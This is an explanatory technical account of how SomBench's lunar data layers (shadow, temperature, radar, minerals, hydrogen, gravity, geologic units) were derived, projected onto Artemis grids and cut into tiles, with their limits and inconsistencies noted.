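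SomBench has one map of average sunlight, with 120-metre pixels, and one of permanently shadowed regions, with 20-metre pixels. Both are calculated from the shape of the terrain rather than observed directly. Mazarico, Neumann and Smith describe the method in *Illumination Conditions of the Lunar Polar Regions Using LOLA Topography*. For each pixel, the computer finds the angle of the horizon in every direction. It then moves the Sun across the sky in small time steps and checks whether the terrain hides it. The average illumination is the share of time the pixel is in sunlight, and a share of zero means permanent shadow.

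The calculation has to cover at least 18.6 years because the Moon's orbit slowly swivels over that period, which slightly changes how high the Sun can get at the poles. A calculation covering only one year could miss the brief times when sunlight reaches a place.

Simulating the full cycle in hourly steps for the 20-metre shadow map of the south would have taken about 165,000 steps per pixel, which was too much computing. Barker and colleagues instead fixed the Sun at the most southerly position it ever reaches and simulated a single summer in 720 steps, because a place that stays dark when the Sun is at its highest will stay dark at all other times. This method can identify permanent shadow but can't give average sunlight, which also depends on the rest of the cycle.

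Their map shows 20,800 square kilometres of permanent shadow within 10 degrees of the south pole, an area about the size of Wales. Mazarico and colleagues had found 16,055 square kilometres in the south using much coarser 240-metre pixels. Part of the increase probably comes from small shadows that the coarser map could not resolve, since patches smaller than a square kilometre make up about 15% of the newer total.

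Those small patches are also the least reliable. To find out how often the map is wrong, Barker and colleagues created artificial terrain, sampled it only where the real laser had hit the ground, added realistic errors and made a shadow map from the result. They then compared the mapped shadows with the terrain's true shadows. They tested two areas, one close to the pole and one at the outer corner of the map, where laser spots are sparser.

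| Size of mapped shadow | Wrongly mapped as permanent, near 88° S | Wrongly mapped as permanent, near 77° S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel (20 m wide) | about 30% | about 50% |
| 5 pixels | 19% | 34% |
| 10 pixels | 12% | 23% |
| 100 pixels (0.04 km²) | 5% | 12% |

The map also misses many shadowed patches. It recovered only about 70% of them by number in the inner area and 40% in the outer one, because a small hollow can easily fall between laser spots. But large craters hold most of the permanent shadow, so the total shadowed area was 97% complete even in the outer area. The map is therefore much more reliable for estimating the shadowed share of a 51-kilometre tile than for checking whether a particular 20-metre hollow is dark. These figures apply to the south. The north has fewer laser measurements, so its error rates may well be higher.

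Average sunlight can be just as sensitive to height. Mazarico and colleagues found that at some polar sites, going up by only 10 metres greatly increases the time in sunlight. An error of a few metres in the height of such a site, or of a ridge on its horizon, could matter to anyone planning to use solar power there. Barker and colleagues also mapped the uncertainty in height and slope, but SomBench's 32 layers don't include those maps.

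Photographs provide a partial check. LROC's *WAC Percentage-Based South Pole Illumination Map* combines 3,807 images from one lunar year to show how often each place within 2 degrees of the south pole was in sunlight. A place that is sunlit in even one image is not permanently shadowed, but a place that stayed dark all year may still get sunlight in another part of the 18.6-year cycle.

Mazarico and colleagues calculated that every permanently shadowed region receives some light scattered from sunlit ground nearby. This light warms the surface slightly, so a shadow map alone isn't enough to determine where ice would survive. SomBench has separate layers for temperature and ice stability.

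## Maps of heat, radar echo, minerals, hydrogen and gravity

The temperature layers come from Diviner, an instrument on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter that has recorded the Moon's reflected sunlight and emitted heat since July 2009. Apart from photographs and heights, most of the other layers come from a radar, two Kaguya instruments, a neutron detector and GRAIL's radio link.

Most of these layers are calculated from what an instrument recorded. For example, a detector in orbit counts neutrons, and the layer gives the hydrogen abundance inferred from those counts. Some layers need little more than calibration and averaging, so they are close to measurements. Others depend on a model of the ground whose assumptions nobody has checked over most of the Moon. SomBench stores both kinds as grids of numbers in the same format, so users have to know how each map was made.

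### Surface temperature through the lunar day

Diviner has two channels for reflected sunlight and seven for infrared light, together covering wavelengths from 0.35 to 400 micrometres. IBM Research gives the Moon's temperature extremes as 121°C in full sun and −246°C in shadowed craters, or 394 and 27 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero). The heat a surface emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, so the hottest ground emits about 45,000 times as much as the coldest. Emission from the hottest ground peaks near 7 micrometres and from the coldest near 107, so no single channel could cover both.

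Bolometric temperature combines the infrared channels into one number. If F is the total heat that leaves each square metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, then

T_bol = (F/σ)^(1/4)

This is the Diviner layer closest to a direct measurement, but its value is higher than the average ground temperature when a pixel contains both warm and cold ground. If half the pixel is at 100 K and half at 200 K, the warm half emits 16 times as much heat, so the value is 171 K rather than the average of 150 K.

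The global layer has 24 maps, one for each 15 degrees of the Sun's movement around the Moon, which takes one lunar hour, or about 29.5 Earth hours. PDS Geosciences Node's *LRO DIVINER*, a page of NASA's planetary archive, describes a global product that matches this layer. It combines all downward-looking observations from July 2009 to April 2015 in cells half a degree (15 kilometres) wide. Researchers fitted these into a daily temperature curve for each cell and interpolated where Diviner had not passed over at the right time of day. Each map therefore shows a typical temperature for that position of the Sun, not the temperature at any actual moment. Patil and colleagues warn that gaps in the observations left artefacts, mostly near sunrise and sunset.

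Near the poles, the maps have 240-metre pixels. They come in separate summer and winter sets, 48 in all, because the Moon's slight tilt means that different polar ground gets sunlight in each season.

Temperatures can differ sharply over distances much shorter than a pixel. Eos' *Lunar Ice Might Be Easier to Reach Than We Thought* reports measurements by ChaSTE, a temperature probe on India's Chandrayaan-3 lander. The surface at the probe peaked at 355 K, hotter than models and Diviner's observations had suggested, while flat ground a metre away reached only 332 K. The slope under the probe probably caused the difference. IBM Research suggests that the new AI model could produce sharper heat maps, but neither Diviner layer has enough detail at that scale to check them.

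### Rocks and loose soil

Rock cools more slowly at night than regolith, the layer of dust and broken rock that covers the Moon. *Lunar surface rock abundance and regolith fines temperatures* (Bandfield, Ghent and colleagues, 2011) used this difference to estimate how much of each Diviner pixel is rock, even though the instrument cannot distinguish individual boulders.

Their method works because warm objects stand out more at short infrared wavelengths. If the rocks are at 180 K and the soil at 100 K at midnight, a patch of rock emits about 35 times as much as an equal area of soil at 18 micrometres, but only three times as much at 75 micrometres. Rocks covering 1% of a pixel would then raise the signal by about a third at the shorter wavelength and by only 2% at the longer one. Researchers fit the readings from three channels to find two unknowns, the fraction of rock and the soil temperature.

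The rock temperature is an input from a model that treats every rock as a thick block of solid basalt, so the result is best read as the area covered by bare rocks about a metre across or larger. A smaller or dust-covered boulder cools faster than the model predicts, so its area is underestimated. The mapped rock abundance is below 1% over most of the Moon.

The same fit gives the soil temperature, which researchers used to make another layer, the night-time regolith temperature anomaly. The PDS Geosciences Node's *LRO DIVINER Global High-Resolution Mosaics (GHRMs)* defines the anomaly as Diviner's temperature minus the temperature a model predicts for typical regolith at that place. The model accounts for latitude, slope, shadows and heat from surrounding terrain. A positive value may mean that the soil holds heat unusually well, or that the model underestimates the heat from a nearby crater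 wall.

The third layer, the H-parameter, describes how quickly the soil gets denser with depth. Hayne, Bandfield and colleagues (2017), in *Global regolith thermophysical properties of the Moon*, write the density at depth z as

ρ(z) = ρ_d − (ρ_d − ρ_s)e^(−z/H)

where the density at the surface, ρ_s, is 1,100 kilograms per cubic metre and the density deep down, ρ_d, is 1,800. If H is 2 centimetres, the density 2 centimetres down is already about 1,540. If H is 10 centimetres, it is only about 1,230. Loose soil stores and conducts less heat, so ground with a large H gets colder at night. Hayne and colleagues calculated cooling curves for different values of H and chose the one that best matched the five to ten night-time observations in a typical pixel. The global average came out at about 7 centimetres.

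Hayne and colleagues used the same surface and deep values for density and heat conductivity everywhere on the Moon, though they acknowledge that all of these vary. If a place has unusually conductive soil, the fit can only account for it by lowering H. The layer is a good guide to how well the top 10 centimetres or so hold heat, but a poor guide to the density at a given depth. They also found that terrain causes artefacts above about 60 degrees latitude, although the map continues to 70.

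All three layers have 240-metre pixels, but the sharpness of the underlying data depends on the orbiter's altitude. One Diviner detector covers about 180 by 300 metres from 50 kilometres up, but about 540 by 900 metres from 150 kilometres, so neighbouring pixels partly repeat the same information at the higher altitude.

The temperature anomaly map is available for 99% of fine-track tiles, but the rock abundance and H-parameter maps are available for only about 35%, even though all three have the same pixel width and latitude limits. Patil and colleagues don't explain the difference.

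### Where ice could survive

Ice in a vacuum sublimates, or turns directly into vapour, at a rate that rises steeply with temperature. A cold trap is ground cold enough for ice to build up faster than it sublimates. *Current Theories of Lunar Ice* (2025) distinguishes cold traps, which are defined by temperature, from permanently shadowed regions. In practice, all the Moon's cold traps lie within permanent shadow, but some shadowed ground gets too much heat from its surroundings to be a cold trap.

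Patil and colleagues cite *Mapping of Ice Storage Processes on the Moon with Time-dependent Temperatures* (Schörghofer and Williams, 2020) as the source for the ice stability layer. Schörghofer and Williams used 11 years of Diviner temperatures to average the sublimation rate over time, whereas earlier maps had classified ground by its peak temperature. A place that warms up only briefly could therefore still count as a cold trap. This increased the cold-trap area within 10 degrees of the south pole by 24%, to 17,000 square kilometres. That is roughly four-fifths of the permanently shadowed area on Barker and colleagues' map of the same region, although the two maps use different data and pixel sizes.

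The ice stability layer gives the depth at which buried ice would be stable. It was calculated by solving the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a material, with Diviner's measurements as the surface temperature. Daily temperature swings fade within several centimetres of the surface, so deeper ice never reaches the midday peak temperature. Soil also slows the escape of vapour, and even a thin layer of dust greatly reduces the loss.

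Only the surface temperatures in this calculation are measured. The layer shows where ice could last if something had delivered it, so a shallow depth is not evidence that ice is there. Ice could also exist outside the mapped area. *Current Theories of Lunar Ice* describes relic ice, left over from an earlier time, which can persist underground for long periods while slowly disappearing.

Many cold traps are also far too small to map. Norbert Schörghofer told SpaceNews that most are less than a metre across and that traps this small make up 10% to 20% of the total cold-trap area. A 240-metre pixel mapped as having no stable surface ice could contain many of them.

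SomBench's ice stability layer covers both poles, but Schörghofer and Williams describe their maps as covering the south polar region. Patil and colleagues cite no other source for the northern map, so users would need to find out how it was made before relying on it.

### Radar echoes, rocks and ice

Mini-RF, the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter's radar, supplies its own illumination, so it can map permanently shadowed craters as easily as sunlit plains. Patterson, Morgan and colleagues list two wavelengths, 12.6 and 4.2 centimetres, in *Availability of LRO Mini-RF S- and X/C-band Data*. SomBench uses 12.6-centimetre maps from the period when Mini-RF both sent the signal and received the echo.

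The reflectivity layer shows the total strength of the radar echo. Slopes facing the radar return more energy, as do surfaces with lumps about as large as the wavelength. Echo strength also depends on the material's electrical properties, so it cannot show on its own which of these factors made a pixel bright.

The second layer uses the polarisation of the echo. Mini-RF transmits waves whose electric field turns like a corkscrew in one direction. A single reflection from a smooth surface reverses that direction, while a second reflection, for instance from the ground to the side of a boulder and back to the orbiter, restores it. The circular polarisation ratio (CPR) is

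CPR = power in the original direction / power in the reversed direction

The ratio is low for smooth ground and high for a field of boulders. Clean, thick ice can also have a high ratio because it absorbs little of the signal, and the signal bounces between cracks and voids inside the ice before coming out. *Chandrayaan-2 Dual-Frequency SAR (DFSAR)* (2021) calls ice's effect on the ratio "distinct, but not unique".

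One of the best-known claims of lunar ice depends on this ambiguous ratio. IBM Research says that a NASA radar on India's Chandrayaan-1 "detected ice in 40 small craters near the north pole" and that NASA estimated the amount at 600 million metric tons. Some researchers interpreted high ratios from that radar and from Mini-RF as a sign of fairly clean ice in the top couple of metres.

*Lunar polar craters* (2013) tested the ice explanation using maps from both radars. If ice caused the high ratios, they should be related to temperature, but within the craters they were not. Instead, the ratios rose with distance from the crater's centre and with the angle at which the radar beam struck the ground. The craters were also deeper for their width than typical polar craters. This fits craters of intermediate age, whose walls are still steep enough to shed loose soil and expose rough rock. The study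 concluded that the high ratios were not evidence of large amounts of ice.

That is a strong argument against using the ratio to detect ice, but it doesn't show that the craters are dry. *Chandrayaan-2 Dual-Frequency SAR (DFSAR)* notes that the Moon's shadowed craters lack the radar-bright areas found at Mercury's poles, which makes large sheets of ice unlikely. But a few per cent of ice mixed into the soil, or ice that only fills the spaces between grains, might barely affect the echo. Patil and colleagues recommend analysing the ratio together with temperature and sunlight, rather than using it alone to detect ice.

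A map of rocks would help distinguish between the two explanations. Rivera-Valentín, Fassett and colleagues (2026) compared radar with rock abundance across the lunar highlands and plains in *Empirical Evaluation of S-band Radar Polarimetric Response to Surface Rock Abundance*. But SomBench's rock map stops at 70 degrees latitude, short of the polar craters where the question of ice arises. It also mainly shows exposed rocks a metre or more across, while radar with a 12.6-centimetre wavelength responds to much smaller ones, including some below the surface.

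The archived radar images were also out of position, as Fassett, Bramson and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improved Orthorectification and Empirical Reduction of Topographic Effects*. The team realigned the images and used an empirical correction to reduce the effects of terrain and viewing angle. On the data page for the mosaics, Fassett cautions that the corrected values are not exactly what the radar would measure in a single pass.

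The sources also differ on the radar maps' coverage. Patil and colleagues list the maps as pole-to-pole, Fraccaro and colleagues call them a mid-latitude product, and Fassett and colleagues report nearly complete coverage at both poles. The maps have large gaps somewhere, since about 40% of the radar pixels in an average coarse tile are empty and more than a third of fine tiles have no radar map.

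### Minerals, iron and titanium from reflected sunlight

Kaguya's Multiband Imager photographed the Moon in eight narrow bands between 415 and 1,550 nanometres. Five of them are between 900 and 1,250 nanometres because iron inside many minerals absorbs light near 1,000 nanometres, or 1 micrometre. The exact position and shape of the absorption depend on the crystal around the iron:

| Mineral | Where absorption is strongest |
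|---|---|
| Low-calcium pyroxene | near 900 nm |
| High-calcium pyroxene | nearer 1,000 nm |
| Olivine | broad, near 1,050 nm |
| Plagioclase | weak, near 1,250 nm |

Pyroxene is common in the dark lava plains, and plagioclase makes up most of the bright highlands. To map the minerals, researchers correct the images for slopes and lighting, then look for the mixture whose calculated brightness in the eight bands best matches each pixel. Different mixtures can look similar in only eight bands, so the stored percentages are estimates that depend on the mixing model. The corrected reflectance layer is closer to what the camera recorded.

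Weathering makes the task harder. Tiny meteorites and particles from the Sun slowly coat the soil grains with microscopic specks of metallic iron, which darken the soil and weaken its absorption bands. The usual method for separating weathering from iron content plots each pixel's brightness at 750 nanometres, R750, against the ratio R950/R750. Soils with the same amount of iron lie roughly along a line, and the lines for different amounts meet near a dark point (x₀, y₀). The direction from that point gives the iron content, and the distance gives the optical maturity:

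OMAT = √((R750 − x₀)² + (R950/R750 − y₀)²)

The name is slightly misleading, because a high value means fresh material and a low value means mature, weathered soil. Three other maps estimate the microscopic iron itself, with 1-kilometre pixels instead of the 60-metre pixels of the main mineral maps.

These maps stop at 55 degrees latitude. Within 10 degrees of each pole, SomBench has mineral maps from Kaguya's Spectral Profiler, which measured a nearly continuous spectrum from about 500 to 2,600 nanometres in steps of 6 to 8 nanometres, fine enough to trace the shape of an absorption band. The instrument recorded spectra only along the track directly below it, and its maps have 1-kilometre pixels. SomBench has no mineral map from either instrument between 55 and 80 degrees, about a sixth of the Moon's surface.

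Researchers estimated titanium from the ratio of the brightness the Wide Angle Camera measured at 321 nanometres to that at 415 nanometres, which is higher over titanium-rich lava. They calibrated the ratio against lunar samples to map titanium dioxide as a percentage by weight. The estimate is less reliable for fresh material, such as the bright rays around young craters, because weathering also changes the ratio. Where the optical maturity map covers the same area, it can help users identify fresh material.

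All of these methods measure only the very top of the soil, so a thin layer of debris from a distant impact can hide a different kind of rock beneath it.

### Hydrogen from neutron counts

Lunar Prospector's Neutron Spectrometer provides information about soil tens of centimetres below the surface. Cosmic rays, fast particles from deep space, strike the soil and knock neutrons out of atoms. These neutrons lose energy as they collide with other atoms, and some then escape into space. In a head-on collision with an atom A times as heavy as itself, a neutron loses a fraction 4A/(1 + A)² of its energy. This is 22% for oxygen and 7% for iron, but 100% for hydrogen, which has almost the same mass as a neutron.

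Soil with more hydrogen slows neutrons more quickly, so fewer escape at the intermediate energies called epithermal. *Performance Study of Compact Semiconductor Neutron Spectrometer HardPix for Lunar Water Mapping* cites earlier calculations for Lunar Prospector in which 1% water by weight reduced the epithermal count to about 70% of its value for dry soil, and 10% water reduced it to about 20%.

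Other elements also affect the neutron count. *Lunar prospector epithermal neutrons from impact craters and landing sites* found only a moderate correlation between the counts and the hydrogen in samples from the Apollo and Luna landing sites, probably because of rare-earth elements, some of which absorb neutrons strongly. The map that Patil and colleagues cite corrects for these elements. David Lawrence and three colleagues made it from Lunar Prospector data, and Lawrence's laboratory, Johns Hopkins APL (2022), announced it as the first complete map of hydrogen on the Moon's surface. The team calibrated the map to Apollo samples and reports in *Global Hydrogen Abundances on the Moon* an average of 47 parts per million, with a systematic uncertainty of about 10. If all that hydrogen were in water, the soil would be about 0.04% water.

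SomBench lists the hydrogen layer as covering only latitudes from 60 degrees to the poles, and attaches it only to the scarce polar tiles. Its pixels are 15 kilometres wide, too coarse to place hydrogen in one small crater. A crater 3 kilometres across fills about 3% of a pixel. If its soil contained 10% water and the rest of the pixel were dry, the pixel's neutron count would fall by about 2.5%, the same drop that less than 0.1% water spread evenly over the whole pixel would cause. The real blurring is worse, because the detector could not focus neutrons and counted those arriving from a wide area below the spacecraft.

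A sharper map would still not show whether the hydrogen is in water, because hydrogen from the solar wind can lodge in soil grains without forming water. *Mission Architecture Using the SpaceX Starship Vehicle* likewise notes that a hydrogen signal from a rover's neutron instrument does not by itself identify water. The layer's main advantage is that it does not depend on sunlight, so it provides evidence about permanently shadowed soil that is independent of the temperature and ice stability maps.

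### Gravity from two spacecraft

GRAIL's two spacecraft orbited the Moon one behind the other and used radio signals to track changes in the distance between them. When the leading spacecraft approached a region with extra mass, the stronger pull sped it up and the gap widened. After it passed, the pull slowed it down while the second spacecraft was still speeding up, so the gap narrowed. Researchers used these changes to model the whole Moon's gravity field.

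SomBench stores the free-air gravity disturbance, which is the difference between the Moon's gravity and that of a smooth reference body. This difference includes the pull of the visible terrain, so mountains tend to appear as positive values. A broad layer of rock 1 kilometre thick, with a density of 2,550 kilograms per cubic metre, adds about 0.001 metres per second squared, or about one part in 1,500 of the Moon's surface gravity. The formula is 2πGρh, where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and h the thickness. To study what lies underground, a researcher has to calculate the terrain's contribution from an elevation map and subtract it.

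The gravity layer can reveal mascons, the concentrations of dense material beneath some large impact basins. Gravity alone can't determine their depth, because a compact mass buried twice as deep exerts the same pull directly above it if it contains four times as much material, although it affects a wider area. The layer's pixels are 20 kilometres wide, so it is suited to basins and large volcanic provinces but can't show whether there is a cave or a patch of dense rock under a particular landing site.

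### The geologic map

The layers differ in how much calculation separates the stored value from the instrument's reading:

| Layer | Instrument reading | Main step to the stored value | Pixel width | Latitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolometric temperature | infrared light | interpolation over the lunar day | 15 km; 240 m near poles | all |
| Radar reflectivity and CPR | radar echoes | correction for terrain and angle | 90 m | all, with large gaps |
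| Multiband Imager reflectance | sunlight in 8 bands | correction for terrain and lighting | 60 m | up to 55° |
| Gravity disturbance | distance between spacecraft | fit of a global gravity field | 20 km | all |
| Hydrogen | neutron counts | correction for other elements; calibration to samples | 15 km | 60° to 90° |
| Titanium | ultraviolet and visible light | calibration to samples | 400 m | up to 70° |
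| Regolith temperature anomaly | infrared light at night | subtraction of a modelled temperature | 240 m | up to 70° |
| Rock abundance | infrared light at night | fit with a modelled rock temperature | 240 m | up to 70° |
| H-parameter | infrared light at night | fit with fixed soil properties | 240 m | up to 70° |
| Minerals, iron and maturity | reflected sunlight | mixing models and calibration formulas | 60 m or 1 km | up to 55°; 80° to 90° |
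| Ice stability depth | infrared light | model of heat flow and ice loss | 240 m | 80° to 90° |
| Geologic map | none of its own | geologists' judgement | 60 m | all |

The United States Geological Survey's 2020 geologic map is the hardest of these to use alongside measurements. Each pixel contains a code for one of 43 units, which geologists defined by texture, shape, composition, rock type and age. No instrument in orbit measures age, so geologists infer it from evidence such as which deposit lies on top of another and how many craters each has. They then assign the unit to one of five periods, from the Pre-Nectarian (oldest) to the Copernican (most recent).

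Unlike the other layers, this judgement combines many clues into a history of the surface, but two competent geologists could draw a boundary in different places. The map is also less precise than its 60-metre pixels imply. At its scale of 1:5,000,000, a line half a millimetre wide on paper covers 2.5 kilometres of ground, or about 42 pixels, and a whole fine tile would be a tenth of a millimetre wide. A boundary that crosses such a tile is unlikely to match a visible change in the photograph, so a model trained to match the two at that scale would learn partly from drafting choices.

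The geologic map also draws on two other SomBench layers, because the geologists revised Apollo-era maps using the Wide Angle Camera's morphologic mosaic and the SLDEM2015 elevation model. If a model can predict the geologic units from those two layers, it has learned something about how geologists interpret them. Its success would not be independent evidence that the units or their ages are correct.

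The codes are labels, although the file stores them as numbers. Averaging codes 10 and 20 would give 15, which may stand for a completely different kind of rock. When Patil and colleagues resampled the map, they therefore gave each new pixel the code of the nearest old one. For continuous quantities such as temperature, they blended neighbouring values.

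## How images and maps were aligned on one grid

Patil and colleagues had to put the photographs and maps into the same coordinates before they could cut matching squares from them. The photographs needed the most work because a raw image doesn't include each pixel's position on the Moon.

### From a raw image to a map

Patil and colleagues describe the same steps for both cameras. An image from the Wide Angle Camera goes through them as follows:

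1. A converter puts the EDR into the working format of ISIS, the US Geological Survey's software for planetary images.
2. An ISIS program called spiceinit attaches the spacecraft's position and the camera's orientation at the moment of exposure. With these, ISIS can calculate the line of sight for every pixel.
3. A calibration program removes the effects of the instrument itself, so that the values represent light from the surface.
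4. Another program reduces a known echo in the electronics, which can repeat a signal from one detector column in another.
5. The mapproject program, from NASA's Ames Stereo Pipeline, turns the image into a map.
6. A last conversion saves the map in a format that lets other programs read a small part without loading the rest.

Most of the alignment happens in the fifth step, called orthorectification. For each pixel of the new map, the program looks up the height of the ground, works out where that point would appear in the camera's view, and takes the brightness from there. It needs the height because high ground appears out of place when the camera views it at an angle. If a point is h metres higher than the program assumes and the camera views it at an angle e from the vertical, the point lands h tan e metres from its true position. If the program ignored the height of a 3-kilometre mountain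 viewed at 30 degrees, the peak would be out of place by 1.7 kilometres, or 17 Wide Angle Camera pixels.

Patil and colleagues took the heights from SLDEM2015, which covers the Moon only up to 60 degrees latitude. Closer to the poles they presumably used the laser-only map, though they don't name the model.

The fine track must have been processed differently, although Patil and colleagues refer to all 1,107 of its sources as EDRs. The dataset's makers most likely took the finished products and only changed their projection. The 432 orthomosaics are merged images that the camera team had already calibrated and projected, so they can't have started as single raw files. Reprocessing the 675 photometry images from raw files would have lost the camera team's alignment between them.

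The finished maps, such as those of minerals and temperature, needed only a change of projection. Patil and colleagues first put the non-polar maps into the equidistant cylindrical projection. They then made virtual rasters, which are small files with instructions for converting parts of a map on demand, so they didn't have to store a separate converted copy of every map for each of the 90 zones they divided the Moon into.

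### Ninety zones and two polar grids

The zones belong to a navigation system that the US Geological Survey designed for Artemis astronauts. McClernan and Dennis give the full specification in *Lunar Grid Systems, Coordinate Systems, and Map Projections for the Artemis Missions*. One of their co-authors, Andrew Annex, also worked on SomBench.

A transverse Mercator projection wraps an imaginary cylinder around the globe along a meridian, a line from pole to pole. The map is accurate near that line and becomes more distorted to the east and west. The lunar system therefore uses 45 strips, each 8 degrees of longitude wide and centered on its own meridian. The equator divides these strips into 90 zones.

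The strips narrow from 243 kilometres wide at the equator to 42 kilometres at 80 degrees latitude. Beyond 80 degrees, each pole has its own polar stereographic grid. The strips can extend to 82 degrees to overlap with these grids, and Patil and colleagues give 82 degrees as the limit of their zones.

Fraccaro and colleagues incorrectly call these projections "equal-area". Both types are conformal, meaning they preserve angles at each point, and McClernan and Dennis note that conformal projections generally do not preserve area. No flat map of a globe can preserve both angles and area, because it would then also preserve every distance, which is impossible.

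The scale factor k, the ratio of a short distance on the map to the same distance on the reference sphere, gives the size of the error. In the zones it is

k = 0.999 / √(1 − cos²φ sin²Δλ)

where φ is latitude and Δλ is the difference in longitude from the central meridian. On the polar grids it is

k = 1.988 / (1 + sin|φ|)

Areas are scaled by k², the square of the projection's scale factor, so they are 0.2% too small along a zone's central meridian, up to 0.3% too large where a zone's edge meets the equator, and 1.2% too small at the poles.

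| Position of coarse tile | Scale factor k | Width on the reference sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Central meridian of a zone | 0.999 | 51.25 km |
| Edge of a zone, at the equator | 1.00144 | 51.13 km |
| Pole | 0.994 | 51.51 km |

The difference hardly matters for training a model, but someone counting craters per square kilometre could correct for it by dividing map areas by k². Ground height has a larger effect, because the same angle of longitude or latitude spans more ground on a plateau than on a low plain. McClernan, Dennis and colleagues (2024) included height in *Lunar Map Projections and Grid Reference System for Artemis Astronaut Surface Navigation* and found that distances in the zones could be up to 6.8 metres per kilometre too short or 5 metres per kilometre too long. They provide maps for correcting these distortions.

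Preserving angles is arguably more useful here than preserving area, because a small round crater stays round anywhere on the grid. A crater detector therefore doesn't have to learn a different shape for each latitude.

The top of a tile points to grid north, which differs from true north by up to about 4 degrees at the edge of a zone. On the polar grids the difference can be anything up to 180 degrees, because the direction of true north changes with longitude while grid north stays fixed. Patil and colleagues don't specify which north their polar aspect maps use, and users need to know this before comparing those maps with the shadows in a photograph.

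### Cutting the images into tiles

The software moves a window of 512 by 512 pixels across each projected image, from left to right and then down. Away from the poles, it rejects any window with even one empty camera pixel. It moves 512 pixels to the right after accepting a window, but only 120 after rejecting one, so that it soon finds the next usable position.

If an image is 2,000 pixels wide and its first 200 columns are empty, the software rejects the windows that start at columns 0 and 120, then accepts those at 240, 752 and 1,264. If it moved 512 pixels after every rejection, it would find only two tiles, at 512 and 1,024.

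The software moves down the image in the same way, by 512 pixels if a row yields at least one tile and by 120 if it doesn't. This can leave out usable ground, because a single accepted tile moves the search down across the full width of the image. NAC images often begin with a band of empty rows, so the software first scans in 120-pixel steps to find where the picture starts.

Under these rules, two tiles from the same non-polar image can't overlap, because the window always moves at least 512 pixels past an accepted tile. The overlaps that Patil and colleagues describe come from separate images of the same ground, and perhaps from the looser search near the poles.

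Coarse tiles also need ultraviolet and elevation data, but Patil and colleagues give two versions of this requirement. Their summary table allows no gaps in either layer away from the poles, while they describe the window as rejecting a tile when a required layer is more than 90% empty. The published averages fit the table's stricter rule. Visible images are only 0.24% empty on average, as expected if all the gaps were in the few polar tiles and those were about a third empty.

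Complete images are hard to find near the poles, so the software accepts a polar window if it contains any valid camera data. It also searches polar images a second time, in some cases by working outwards in four directions from tiles it has already found. A column in the catalogue marks tiles with gaps in the photograph or the terrain layers, so users can leave them out.

The software also drops any tile that crosses a zone boundary, which makes it possible to keep test areas separate from training areas later. To find these tiles, it converts each tile's outline to latitude and longitude, draws a box around it and compares the zones of two opposite corners. Together, those corners give the tile's minimum and maximum latitude and longitude, so the check should catch every crossing.

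This rule may leave a gap in the coarse track around each pole, which Patil and colleagues don't mention. A coarse tile is 51.2 kilometres wide, and the zones are narrower than that beyond about 78 degrees latitude. If the software applied the rule exactly as described, the coarse track has no tiles between about 78 degrees and the start of the polar grid at 80 or 82 degrees. Fine tiles avoid this problem because they are small enough to fit anywhere.

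### Fitting every layer to the tile

After the software has cut all the photographs into tiles, it attaches the other layers to each tile. Because this is a separate step, the software reads each very large NAC image only once, and several computers can work on different layers at the same time.

A tile's width is rarely a whole number of map pixels. For example, 51,200 metres divided by 60 is 853.33. The software therefore adjusts the pixel size slightly:

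N = round(extent / resolution)

new resolution = extent / N

Here extent is the width of the tile, and N is the number of pixels along one side. For the 60-metre elevation model, N is 853 and the new pixels are 51,200/853 = 60.02 metres wide. For gravity, 51,200/20,000 = 2.56, which rounds to 3, so the pixels shrink from 20 to 17.07 kilometres.

| Layer | Original pixel width | Pixels along a coarse tile | Pixels along a fine tile |
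|---|---|---|---|
| NAC stereo elevation | 3 m | not attached | 171 of 2.99 m |
| Main elevation model | 60 m | 853 of 60.02 m | 9 of 56.89 m |
| Rock abundance | 240 m | 213 of 240.38 m | 2 of 256 m |
| Roughness | 1 km | 51 of 1,003.92 m | 1 of 512 m |
| Hydrogen | 15 km | 3 of 17.07 km | 1 of 512 m |
| Gravity | 20 km | 3 of 17.07 km | 1 of 512 m |

The published rule fails for gravity in a fine tile because 512/20,000 rounds to zero, and the second formula would then divide by zero. Patil and colleagues list one value of 512 metres, so the software must use a minimum of one pixel.

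With a whole number of pixels, every layer starts and ends exactly at the tile's corners. The pixels still don't match one to one, because a coarse tile has 512 camera pixels but 853 elevation pixels along each side. Fraccaro and colleagues resampled the terrain layers again to the camera's grid before training the model.

Resampling the maps onto a shared grid adds no detail. Hydrogen and gravity have the same pixel width in a coarse tile, although the original hydrogen map was finer. About 1,500 fine tiles fit inside one original gravity pixel. Neighbouring tiles may have slightly different gravity values, but only because the software blended the values of nearby pixels. When the fine elevation layer is enlarged from 171 to 512 pixels across, each stored height is spread over about nine pixels.

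Resampling can remove detail. The software's default method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. Suppose a map has one pixel with a value of 100 surrounded by zeros. If the new pixel centres fall exactly between the old ones, the result is four pixels of 25, which keeps the total but flattens the peak. A map could be resampled up to three times, first into the cylindrical projection, then into a zone and finally onto the tile's own grid. Hot spots or boulder fields only a pixel or two across would be blurred the most.

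For each tile, the software reads one extra pixel of the source map on every side, so that pixels at the edge have neighbours to average. When it converts the tile's outline from one projection to another, it uses 21 points along each side instead of just the corners, because a straight line in one projection can be a curve in another.

The software also matches surface temperature to the time of day in the photograph. It compares the Sun's position in the photograph with its position in each of the 24 global temperature maps, then adds a second copy of the closest map. The Sun moves 15 degrees between maps, so the closest one is always within 7.5 degrees of the photograph, or about 15 hours of the Moon's month-long day.

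### Missing data

If more than 90% of a layer is empty within a tile, the catalogue lists the layer as missing and gives the exact empty fraction. The software marks empty pixels as NaN ("not a number") rather than filling them with estimates, so users have to decide how to handle them.

A stricter rule applies to layers that contain several maps. If one map is missing, the whole layer counts as missing, so a gap in one mineral's map would also remove the maps of the other minerals. This may explain why Kaguya's Multiband Imager has mineral maps for only 76% of coarse tiles but reflectance images for 93%, even though both cover the same latitudes.

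The published averages for empty pixels also need caution. In the coarse track, Patil and colleagues evidently counted a missing layer as 100% empty. The map of permanent shadow, for example, exists for 0.7% of tiles and averages 99.29% empty. In the fine track, about 65% of tiles have no H-parameter file, so by the same method that layer should average at least 65% empty, but the published figure is 1.15%. Patil and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the catalogue entries for individual tiles are a safer guide than the averages.

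The software also limits each measurement to a fixed range, such as 0 to 100% for a mineral. An estimate of 104% becomes 100%, and the finished file doesn't record the change.

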